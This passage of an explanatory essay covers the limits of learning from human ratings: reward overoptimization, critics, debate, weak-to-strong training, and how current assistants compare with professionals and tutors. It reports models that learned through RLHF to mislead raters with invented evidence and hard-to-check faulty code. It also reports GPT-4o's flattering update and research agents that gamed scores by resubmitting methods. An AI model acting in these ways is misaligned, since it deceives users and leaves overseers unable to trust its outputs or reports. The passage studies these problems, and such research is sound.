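In these experiments, RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked no better than stopping the training early. At a given divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

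Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the ratings, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

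### Fresh ratings and several reward models

One repair is to collect new ratings as the system changes, as Christiano and colleagues did when they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. The reward model then sees the kinds of answers that the system has begun to write. Gao and colleagues work out what this could achieve if developers divide the training into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model for each:

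R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

In the table, the smaller reward model gives a gain of 0.79 at d = 10. With four rounds of ratings, the formula gives 6.3, because each round stops at d = 2.5, well before the decline. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

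Another repair is to train several reward models and act on their average score, or on the lowest score any of them gives. If one overrates a strange answer, the others may not. T-REX used five networks in this way for its simulated robots. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that combining reward models and scoring uncertain answers pessimistically can each reduce over-optimisation. It also cites a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that such combinations reduce the problem without eliminating it. Reward models fitted to the same ratings can share a mistake, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

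Neither repair deals with mistakes in the ratings. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's choices as correct by definition, so they measured only the gap between a reward model and its raters. They acknowledge a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want.

### When the raters are misled too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that second gap with human raters. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

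For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests. In all three cases, RLHF barely increased the share of correct outputs.

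| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance, though they were no less careful than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward.

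After RLHF, the model's outputs were harder to judge. Before, it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program, but the earlier program failed the rater's first test.

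When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct outputs, and its wrong ones misled raters far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the cause. One detection method had caught almost all the faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance in this study.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings than the reading result, because its reward came from two easy tests rather than from a person. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the raters worked under tight time limits. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can happen than of its size today.

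### The flattering GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

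The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged they can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

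The episode does show how ratings can mislead the people who decide whether to release a model. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

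People could recognise this fault, unlike the raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A user may enjoy one flattering answer but object after a week of them. Similarly, the shoppers studied by Liang and colleagues changed their ratings once they knew what they had bought.

### A ceiling or a wrong turn

Training can reach a ceiling, where more of it brings no further improvement. It can also lower real quality while ratings or reward scores continue to rise, which is a separate problem with different causes.

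The earlier calculations for a judge who picks the best of many drafts assumed that the judge's errors were unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues show that if such errors and quality are both normally distributed, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls as the score increases. If errors vary as much as quality does, for example, quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score.

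Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the system improves its score. Gao and colleagues suspect this happens when answers move outside the range of the examples the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better in all those examples, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the system will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping.

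Aouad and colleagues give a formula for a ceiling. In their model, the most that anyone can gain from M comparisons with a divergence of K is

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. If σ and p are both 1, the ceiling is about 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only 37%.

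In the model, comparisons provide no information about answers that don't appear in them, whereas T-REX depends on a reward model generalizing to new situations. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues fitted real reward models to between 600 and 300,000 choices by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain grew at close to the predicted rate. This held even after they added enough noise to change a third of the choices.

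Neither this formula nor Gao and colleagues' curves include the skill of the people who gave the demonstrations or ratings. A system can surpass its demonstrators before its reward model begins to mislead it, as T-REX did in Breakout, or go wrong while still far below them, as T-REX did in Hero. Over-optimisation therefore seriously limits learning from ratings, but it isn't evidence that progress stops at human level.

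Training that lowers a model's quality can do more harm than training that merely stops improving it. If quality levels off, the developer wastes computing power, but the councillor still gets a summary as good as last month's. If quality falls, the councillor gets a worse summary from a model that the developer believes has improved. The developer could avoid this by stopping at the peak, but finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues had the gold model for this, and OpenAI had testers whose doubts it overruled. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the raters couldn't supply that measure, and the researchers needed the known answers to see that the model had hardly improved.

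## Whether people with help can judge work beyond them

In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the raters who were misled by the models worked alone and had only minutes for each answer. With help, they might have noticed the invented evidence. If so, the rater ceiling would depend on raters' tools as well as their own ability, and developers could raise it. But most of the proposed tools are AI systems, which can also be wrong.

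To test such a tool, researchers need to know the right answers when the raters don't. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes several ways to get them. Researchers can run a program and see what happens, or pay experts to check what ordinary raters have judged. Neither method will always be available, because some outcomes are too dangerous to try and eventually no expert will know more than the system. Researchers can also put a flaw in an answer of unknown quality. The altered version is almost certainly worse, so they know which of the two a good judge should prefer. The main difficulty is making the planted flaws look natural.

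### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's work, so that raters only have to confirm them.

Leike describes how he and his colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a model to write helpful criticism of ChatGPT's answers to programming requests. People first inserted bugs into such answers and recorded them. The trained model missed significantly fewer bugs than ChatGPT, and Leike estimated that matching this gain through the prediction stage alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing power. But the test bugs were of the same kind as those in the training data.

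The team also tested whether the critic made people better judges. Raters tried to pick out faulty programs written by a model, without running them. Those with the critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike expected a stronger effect from critics built on better models. Models have become much better at programming since then, so this result is weak evidence about what critics can do now.

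The value of a critic also depends on how raters handle its mistakes. Suppose 50 of 100 flood-warning programs contain a bug. A rater working alone rejects 20 of the faulty programs and approves everything else. A critic reports a bug in 40 of the faulty programs, but also in 25 of the sound ones.

| What the rater does | Faulty programs rejected | Sound programs approved | Correct judgements out of 100 |
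|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Accepts every criticism | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Accepts only criticisms that prove correct | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The critic finds twice as many bugs as the rater, yet a rater who trusts it completely does worse than one with no help. A critic therefore raises the ceiling mainly for flaws that people can confirm once they know where to look. A rater can run the program on the input that the critic says will crash it, but a patient told that a diagnosis overlooked a rare disease usually has no such test. Even the careful rater in the example approves ten faulty programs, because the critic didn't mention their bugs.

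Raters could use a second AI system to check the first one's criticism. Leike argues that checking the criticism should be easier still, since each assistant has a simpler job than the one it checks. But two critics built from the same model may overlook the same bug. Yang and colleagues warn that the less feedback relies on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it becomes to such correlated errors.

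### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two systems defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Suppose one system counts 450 threatened homes in a 200-page flood report and the other counts 400. The judge can't read the whole report, but can ask each system how many homes are in the first 100 pages and how many are in the last 100. Since the systems disagree about the total, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge splits that half in two and repeats the process. After at most eight rounds, a single page is left, and the judge can count the homes on it.

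Only one of the systems has to be right for this to work. But if both are copies of a model that misreads a table, they will agree on the wrong number and the judge won't learn of the mistake. The answer must also depend on something the judge can check. No single page settles whether a summary gives too much space to insurance, so on a question like that the judge may side with whichever system argues better.

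Leike reports an experiment on a related idea he calls checkability training. The researchers trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small model that its solutions were right. They trained another to convince the small model of wrong solutions, and they trained the small model to tell the difference. Unlike debaters, the two larger models never replied to each other, and each kept the same role.

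People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the training went on, they became faster and more accurate. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Checkability training therefore raised the rater ceiling by making the work easier to judge, but the model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggests letting a model reason freely and then write a version people can follow, which his team had not tried.

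### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

A rater who can't judge a 50-year flood plan as a whole may be able to judge parts of it, such as whether the rainfall figures match the records and whether the costs add up. Other people or AI systems can check the parts the rater doesn't understand.

Mistakes in the parts can add up, though. If a verdict depends on 100 checks and each is right 99% of the time, all of them will be right only 37% of the time. If three people make each check and the majority decides, this rises to 97%, as long as their mistakes are independent. If all three rely on the same AI helper and it gives them a wrong figure, the majority will be wrong too.

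Some faults don't belong to any one part, since two chapters of the plan might each make sense but assume different river levels. Someone also has to decide how much each part matters. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, with separate scores for the aims, the approach and the proposal as a whole. They found that 21% of the researchers' disagreements were about how to value a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or how to combine them. Scoring the parts separately doesn't settle that kind of disagreement.

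### Strong students with weak teachers

A system might also correct its raters' mistakes by itself, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023 by using a small model in place of the human rater. As Leike describes the experiment, they trained the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then had it label the other half, where it made some mistakes. They trained a larger model on those imperfect labels and compared it with the same model trained on correct ones.

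The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and its student is right 75% of the time when trained on the teacher's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

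Some students were about 10,000 times as large as their teachers, measured by the computing power used to train them. On a range of language tasks, students did better than their teachers, and larger students did better than smaller ones. On reward modelling, students of every size were hardly better than their teachers.

Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF won't keep working as systems become more capable than their raters. A system could then perform far below its ability. He cautioned that people differ from small models, so the experiment is only an analogy. He thought human raters in 2024 could still usually tell whether an assistant's answer was good.

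A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned much of what the task requires, and the labels only need to show it which distinction to make. Suppose a teacher labels flood summaries as accurate or inaccurate and mislabels a random 25% of them. The student can already recognise accuracy, and nothing else it can recognise predicts the labels better. If the student always gives the more probable label, it will be right every time.

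Now suppose the teacher's mistakes all come from calling long summaries accurate. The student can also recognise length, and the rule "accurate or long" fits the labels perfectly. A student that learns this rule will be right 75% of the time, like its teacher. A more capable student isn't protected from this, since it may be better at learning the pattern in the teacher's mistakes.

For numerical labels, there is a simple mathematical result. Let f be the correct answer, t the teacher's label and s the rule available to the student that comes closest to the teacher's labels in average squared error. Suppose the correct rule is one of those available to the student, and that averaging any two of the available rules gives another. Then

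E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(t − f)²] − E[(s − t)²]

The formula is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If the teacher's mean squared error is 6, and the student's answers still differ from the teacher's by 4 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 2. If the student reproduces the teacher's labels exactly, that difference is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. The student improves on its teacher because it can't copy the teacher's mistakes, as with Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists.

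Better training methods may help on preferences too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the upper limit 90%, the researchers' method would be about 67% accurate and the agents' about 89%.

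Several of the agents' methods used the student's internal knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One kept only the half of the labels that best fitted how the student's network grouped the examples, and it had a PGR of 0.75.

The result is less relevant to human raters than it looks. Although the students learned from weak labels, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, receive scores based on the correct labels, and choose the method that worked best. A developer whose raters can't recognise good work doesn't have such scores.

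The methods also didn't always work on other tasks and models. The best one carried over to judging mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming, where the student model had less knowledge to begin with. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the model's knowledge.

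### When the experts disagree

Judging a research proposal means predicting whether an untested idea will work. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them, with four reading each one. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues checked the revised judgements against those of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. After the discussions, agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about, but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. The samples are small, but the results give little reason to think that hearing another person's arguments reliably improves a judge.

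About a third of the disagreements arose because someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. An AI critic could point out these problems. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work. A critic could offer its own prediction, but the researchers couldn't check it without running the experiment.

To test whether models could judge the proposals, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. At a low-effort setting,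 where it reasoned less before choosing, Fable 5 matched their choices only 48% of the time.

Part of the problem was that the models consistently gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. A rater who relied on one of these models for advice would probably pick up the same bias.

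A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. *TASTE* treats the researchers' choices as correct, so a model that judged proposals better than they did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

Models also have trouble writing good proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by six models with papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the models' proposals lower, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Presentation is easier for a rater to judge than expected success, so models are likely to learn it better from ratings.

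### When results can be measured

AI systems have done much better at research where they could test their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and invented facts, that existing tests can measure. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, checked the model's score and tried again. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

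Each method was judged by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for flattery. All ten also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours for each one. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

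The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result for each fault was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the agents' lead may therefore be luck. But someone who can try 150 ideas doesn't need to be good at predicting which will work. Researchers who only read a proposal can give an opinion on how well a technique will work, but they can measure it when training a model with it takes half an hour. That may be why agents can do well here even though models choose between proposals in *TASTE* little better than chance.

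Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. They measured the results with an automated audit, in which a model acts out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The comparison covers only the ten faults, but it suggests that a weaker supervisor can substantially improve a stronger model if it can measure its progress.

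Measurement also allowed the agents to cheat. Chen and colleagues caught them doing so in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. People still had to decide which faults to measure and whether the tests captured them. If nobody has noticed a fault, there is no test for it and so no score for the agents to improve.

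## How assistants now compare with people at helping

Much of the evidence about the two ceilings comes from small models, games and simulated experts. Tests of current assistants on medical questions, office work, programming and teaching are closer to the help people ask for. In most of these tests, experts rate the work, but a few, mainly trials of AI tutors, measure results instead.

### Doctors' criteria for medical answers

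OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that an assistant has to answer. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria for marking the answers, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

score = points the answer earns / all the positive points available

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The physicians give 10 points for advising urgent care, 5 for asking the baby's age and 5 for explaining how to take a temperature, and subtract 5 for recommending aspirin. An answer that advises urgent care and explains how to take a temperature but also recommends aspirin earns 10 of the 20 available points, or 50%.

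OpenAI also had physicians write answers. Those who worked without AI scored lower than the models. Others tried to improve the models' answers. They improved answers from September 2024 models, but their revisions of answers from April 2025 models scored no better than the originals.

The first comparison is unfair to the physicians, who wrote shorter answers than the models and so were less likely to meet every criterion. Answering strangers in a chat window isn't their usual work either. Revising is a fairer test, because a physician who starts from a long answer only has to correct it or add what is missing. By 2025, the typical physician had little to contribute on that test.

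However, physicians also supplied the criteria. A model can beat one physician by including more of what physicians collectively want, but it gets no credit for a correct point that none of them thought of. The test also didn't involve patients acting on the advice, so its scores reflect what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, meaning that people rate the advice without seeing its results.

### Paid professional work

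*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

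These figures count ties as successes, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% if any comparisons were ties. If two equally skilled people tie in a share t of comparisons, each wins or ties in (1 + t)/2 of them. With ties in 20% of comparisons, equal skill gives a score of 60%. GPT-5.4's 83% is therefore above the professionals' level unless the experts called about two-thirds or more of the comparisons ties.

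This is good evidence against a strict imitation ceiling at the level of the typical professional. It isn't evidence against a rater ceiling, since the experts could see that the model's work was better. The work's appearance may also have improved its ratings. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for its accuracy.

Longer projects have been much harder for AI systems. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. In October 2025, evaluators judged the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

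The model's work was at least as good as the professional's in 41.3% of projects. This doesn't mean that its work was 41% as good as a professional's, or that it could take over 41% of a freelancer's job. The professional's work was better in the other 58.7% of projects, so the model was still below the professionals' level. A client who gave the model every project would get work of professional standard about two times in five, and would still need a way to identify which projects met that standard.

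The best scores on the two tests in autumn 2025 were 47.6% and 2.5%. The gap was so large partly because a long project can fail in more places. Suppose a project has ten parts and a client would reject it if any part were bad. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time would complete 2.4% of projects acceptably. At 91.5%, it would complete 41%. The rise in the index over 13 months could therefore reflect a smaller improvement in how reliably agents complete each part.

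### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming tests usually run the code and check the result. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correctness is no longer enough to distinguish good models. Their test, from the coding company Cognition, assesses whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, would merge the model's change.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version of the FrontierCode benchmark, in which an agent worked alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Its solution had to pass tests the agent had not seen and satisfy criteria written by a maintainer. These covered whether the change worked, whether it broke anything else, and whether it followed the project's style and conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best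 result in Anthropic's comparison.

A model could fix a crash in a flood-warning program by copying the same 50 lines into six places. The program would pass its tests, but the next programmer to change that code would have to update all six copies. A reward based only on those tests would not penalize the duplication.

The 49.1% figure doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a typical human contributor, because maintainers also reject many changes that people write. A comparison would require grading contributors' first attempts at the same problems in the same way.

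### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers can evaluate tutoring by testing what students learned, instead of relying on whether an explanation looks good. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
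| Students | 1,763, in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | About 2,400 undergraduates |
| Tutor | Google's Gemini, in its Guided Learning mode | Khanmigo, alongside Khan Academy exercises | An assistant based on GPT-4o and course materials |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| When students used it | In lessons their teachers had planned around it | When they chose to, during exercises | When they chose to |
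| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Classes without the assistant |
| Effect | Test scores up 0.26 SD | Test scores up 0.06–0.08 SD a year | Final grades down 0.37 SD within the same courses |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by a team from Google and the organisation Fab AI, describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini in half of their lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside organisation set the tests. The gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, but the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

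Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The benefit rose by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. If that pattern holds across the range, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 SD, while one who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee that randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The students' gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy exercises without an AI tutor. Almost all the students tried Khanmigo, but they made little use of it. The median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the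 exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded the organisation that makes the tutor, emphasises a larger figure from the trial, 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That figure is for the whole programme, including the exercises, so it doesn't show that the tutor helped. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring at about 0.3 SD, but intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year per student, compared with about $15 for this programme.

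At Maryland, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors to teach with or without an AI assistant. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, final grades in the same courses were 4.12 points lower out of 100 where students had access to it. Across the full sample, the drop was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant. Only 14.6% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it once.

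Use of the assistant can't plausibly explain the lower grades, because if it harmed only the students who used it, each would have had to lose about 28 points. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests that offering the assistant may have led students to use other AI tools by signalling that AI was acceptable. Students with access also spent less time on the course website and may have gone to fewer office hours. Chance differences between instructors may also account for some of the gap, since there were only 30 instructors and they taught different classes.

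### Why the results differ

The trials differ most clearly in whether anyone made sure students worked with the tutor. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students used Gemini for at least the planned 12 hours, and students mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5% of conversations. At Maryland, nearly three-quarters of requests were for answers, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

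Making a tutor easier to reach doesn't seem to be enough to get students to use it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a student who wants to use it well, but that most students don't use it that way.

A further trial supports this explanation. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the assessments were supervised paper exams, so students couldn't have had AI do the work. But none of these trials varied the lesson plan while keeping the tutor, students and subject the same, so differences between the models or in the comparison groups'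 teaching may also have contributed.

The trial in Sierra Leone compared a teacher who had Gemini with a teacher who didn't, so it can't show whether Gemini teaches better than a person. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors more directly. It randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Both kinds of tutor saw a student's mistakes on an earlier test but not the questions on the final one. Students learned about equally well from AI and human tutors.

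*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. A Google model wrote messages to the students, and expert tutors checked each message and could edit it before sending it. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports that the tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with little or no editing. It also reports that students who had worked with the supervised AI succeeded 66% of the time on the next, harder topic, compared with 61% for those with human tutors and 56% for those who received fixed hints. The five-point lead over human tutors is weak evidence that the AI was better, because the trial was small and tutors had corrected some of the AI's messages.

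At Harvard, 194 physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around active learning. Their median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, although they spent less time with the tutor. The researchers had designed the tutor specifically for those lessons and tested the students immediately afterwards.

An AI tutor can do about as well as a human one once a student is working with it, but getting the student to work is a different skill. A teacher can notice a pupil who has stopped writing and walk over, whereas Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, mostly waited for a message. Training on ratings of conversations may not help much with this, because raters don't see the students who didn't ask for help.

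### Approval of tutors that did not help

Students can like an AI tutor without learning any more by using it. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in 2023. Some practised mathematics with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints, and some with neither.

| | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
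|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Students who had used the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the test. Ordinary ChatGPT had made students learn less, but they didn't think it had. A developer who trained either tutor on ratings students gave straight after practice would have rewarded it for help that didn't last. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users drew on their thumbs-up ratings and carried a similar risk.

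A comparison of two economics classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst also found higher satisfaction without better results. One class could use AI with guidance and the other could not, and their exam results were about the same, according to CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds*. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, Christian Rojas, who led the study, reports that students with AI rated the instructor's preparation and use of class time more highly. They also said they spent less time on homework and exam preparation. If their reports were accurate, they learned about as much in less time, a benefit that may justify their greater satisfaction.

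Teachers' approval was a better guide to results in Sierra Leone, where they praised Gemini and scores rose. They said it had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics, but also that some students struggled with reading or with the devices, which fits the finding that weaker students gained less.

Ratings can also fall when average results don't. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in which 193 teachers at a Turkish private school chain either received an AI assistant or taught as usual. Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable and less interesting, but their average achievement didn't change. Achievement did fall among students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with. The students' ratings were a poor guide to the average effect on test scores, but they may have reflected a loss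 of quality that mattered most in the weaker teachers' classes.

### Why no score isolates one source of skill

Even an accurate comparison with people can't show which part of an assistant's training made it good, because current assistants learn from demonstrations, ratings and rewards for checkable answers together. If a model writes a better flood summary than a professional, it may have pooled what many writers know, learned from raters what readers prefer, or become more careful through practice on mathematics and code.

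Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they used more computing power to reason for longer, received more background information or had better supporting software. None of these changes involves new training, so part of the difference between two scores may come from how the testers ran the models.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to train several copies of one model, leaving out a different source each time. Comparing finished products, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, can't separate them because the products differ in many ways at once.

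Tests whose answer keys are written by people can also make a system look worse than people when it is actually better. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the experts who write the key are right 90% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with the key only 86% of the time. A person who makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts will score 100%, despite being less accurate than the system.

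When judges directly compare two pieces of work, as in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, they can prefer the machine's work, which avoids part of this problem. But they can still give credit only for advantages they notice.

### Checkable and open-ended work

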